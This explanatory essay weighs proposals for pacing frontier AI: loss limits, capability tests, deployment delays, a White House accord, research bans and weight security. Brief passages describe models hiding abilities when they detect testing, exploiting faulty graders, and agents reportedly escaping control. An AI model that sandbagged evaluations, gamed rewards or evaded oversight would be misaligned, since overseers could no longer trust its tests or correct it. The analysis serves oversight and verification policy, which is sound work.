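The proposal is still an outline and does not specify who would judge compliance. Soon after its publication, several OpenAI employees said it was not a specific plan. Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

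### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic that a limit on loss would have three drawbacks, the first being that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the figures he used.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
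| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think the same problem could recur at a much higher level of capability. They consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could probably build still more capable systems without crossing the limit.

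Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to train a model to reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless token. The probability of every correct token would fall by a tenth, which would raise the loss by:

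−ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105

A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of about 0.785 and appear weaker than the first OpenAI models to solve open mathematical problems. The developer could remove the behavior in later training.

An auditor who could read the training code and data would probably catch such a crude trick. Auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But some changes that raise the loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, have legitimate purposes, so it may be unclear whether a developer is cheating.

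The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to exploit a faulty grader instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

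Lorica also notes a concern from Anthropic's reply that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If efficiency improved tenfold during a one-year pause, the first run afterward could use ten times the effective compute on the same chips. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could use those methods sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit progress in pretraining algorithms as well. Even without that limit, they favor a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the pause would gain time and developers could improve the standard later. Their argument is convincing only if the jump after the pause does not cancel the time gained.

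### Why developers' loss figures are not comparable

A common limit also needs a common scale. Each company measures loss on its own private code, which may be easier or harder to predict than its competitors' code. The companies also split text into tokens differently. If a model gives a whole passage the probability P, and its tokenizer splits the passage into N tokens, the loss per token is:

L = −ln(P) / N

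Suppose two equally good models give a passage the same probability, with −ln(P) equal to 750. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. A limit of 0.70 would block only the second model. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so such a limit would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Even Claude 1, from March 2023, has a raw loss of 0.313, well below 0.70, and would be blocked.

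Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the different tokenizers but not for the different test data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one test set for every company. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss. Even on the same text, the model with the lower loss may not be the better one. Veličković (2026) presents evidence against blindly trusting loss to choose between models.

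### Testing finished models and delaying their use

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add a capability score for the finished model, which would include the gains from reinforcement learning. He would also test whether models can evade monitoring and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Because outsiders cannot use unreleased models, he suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

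These measurements also have problems. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares Epoch AI's capability index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modeling assumptions. A rise from 170 to 180 may not represent the same progress as a rise from 130 to 140. This matters more for a limit on points gained per year than for a fixed ceiling, which only requires ranking models correctly. A model that recognizes that it is being tested may hide its ability to evade monitoring. AI's effect on research is also hard to measure, as the wide range in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

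The measurements could support a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Developers would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. A 30-day wait would have little effect if a new generation took six months to build. If AI cut that to a few days, the wait would limit research to about 12 generations a year. But companies would accumulate models more capable than the ones they were using, and could start using them all as soon as the rule ended.

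OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down at times, but neither company's decision committed other developers to do the same. OpenAI's leaders say that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November.

### The White House accord

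On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence," his term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are to be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. For now, the accord creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

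None of these measures limits how capable a model may become. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external audits could still be useful if auditors had enough access to confirm a loss figure or a delay. The companies also agreed to develop safety standards, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that discussing loss limits could help develop them.

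Companies that police themselves may miss serious failures or hide them. The Rupture Brief reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. The allegation has not been proven.

### Banning research and tracking researchers

A limit on loss or compute still lets developers look for better methods. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban some lines of research to stop that search. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such a ban to restrain AI for more than a few months.

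Officials would enforce such a limit partly by tracking and interviewing leading researchers, who are few enough that someone might notice if many left for a secret government program. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. A state might also keep inspectors out of its classified laboratories even if it had no forbidden program there, which would leave its rivals unsure whether it had one.

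AI-run research would make tracking people much less effective, because officials could not find AI researchers by interviewing people. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running a trillion-parameter model could support up to 64 AI researchers around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second. This would leave no chips for experiments, but the AI researchers could still analyze published results, write code and work on theory.

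### Secrecy about methods and protection of weights

Secrecy about methods makes followers repeat the research but does not slow the leader. Employees who change jobs already weaken that secrecy, and AI could weaken it further by helping followers rediscover the methods, perhaps without many chips.

Secrecy also makes oversight harder, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses helped competitors judge its position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Independent evaluators can reduce the conflict by checking confidential data without publishing it, but the public then has to trust them.

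Protecting a model's weights stops a follower from stealing them and skipping training altogether. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. A company can restrict access to the files and limit how much data leaves its servers, but neither measure stops distillation.

A model that can do research is a more valuable target for theft than one that can only answer questions, because a thief could have the model improve itself. The thief would still need chips to run it and test its ideas. So as AI does more of the research, restricting research increasingly means restricting compute.

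### What an outsider can check

A limit that only the developer can verify depends on the developer's honesty. The alternatives to compute limits mostly have this weakness.

| What the rule covers | What an outsider can check alone | What requires the developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The approximate capacity of large sites, from chip sales, power use and satellite images | What the chips are computing |
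| Pretraining loss | The loss of pretrained models that anyone can download | The loss of other models |
| Capability after training | Test scores of models available to the public | Test scores of internal models |
| Delay before use in research | Almost nothing | Records of which models the company uses |
| Banned research | Publications and the movements of well-known researchers | Unpublished and AI-run work |
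| Secrecy about methods | Leaks that become public | Who can see the methods |
| Protection of weights | Thefts that become public | Security inside the company |

Only compute gives an outsider much evidence before a model exists. That evidence is incomplete, but an outsider who counts a developer's chips can put an upper limit on what the developer can do with known methods. Tests of a public model come too late to prevent its training, and the developer may already have a better one, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

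Evaluators inside the companies could check loss, capability and delays much earlier. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is practical, but METR was there by invitation, and Anthropic canceled one of the planned checks. To enforce a limit, evaluators would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw. A US law could give them that right at American companies but not at Chinese laboratories, where outsiders would still have to rely mainly on what they could learn about the laboratories' chips.
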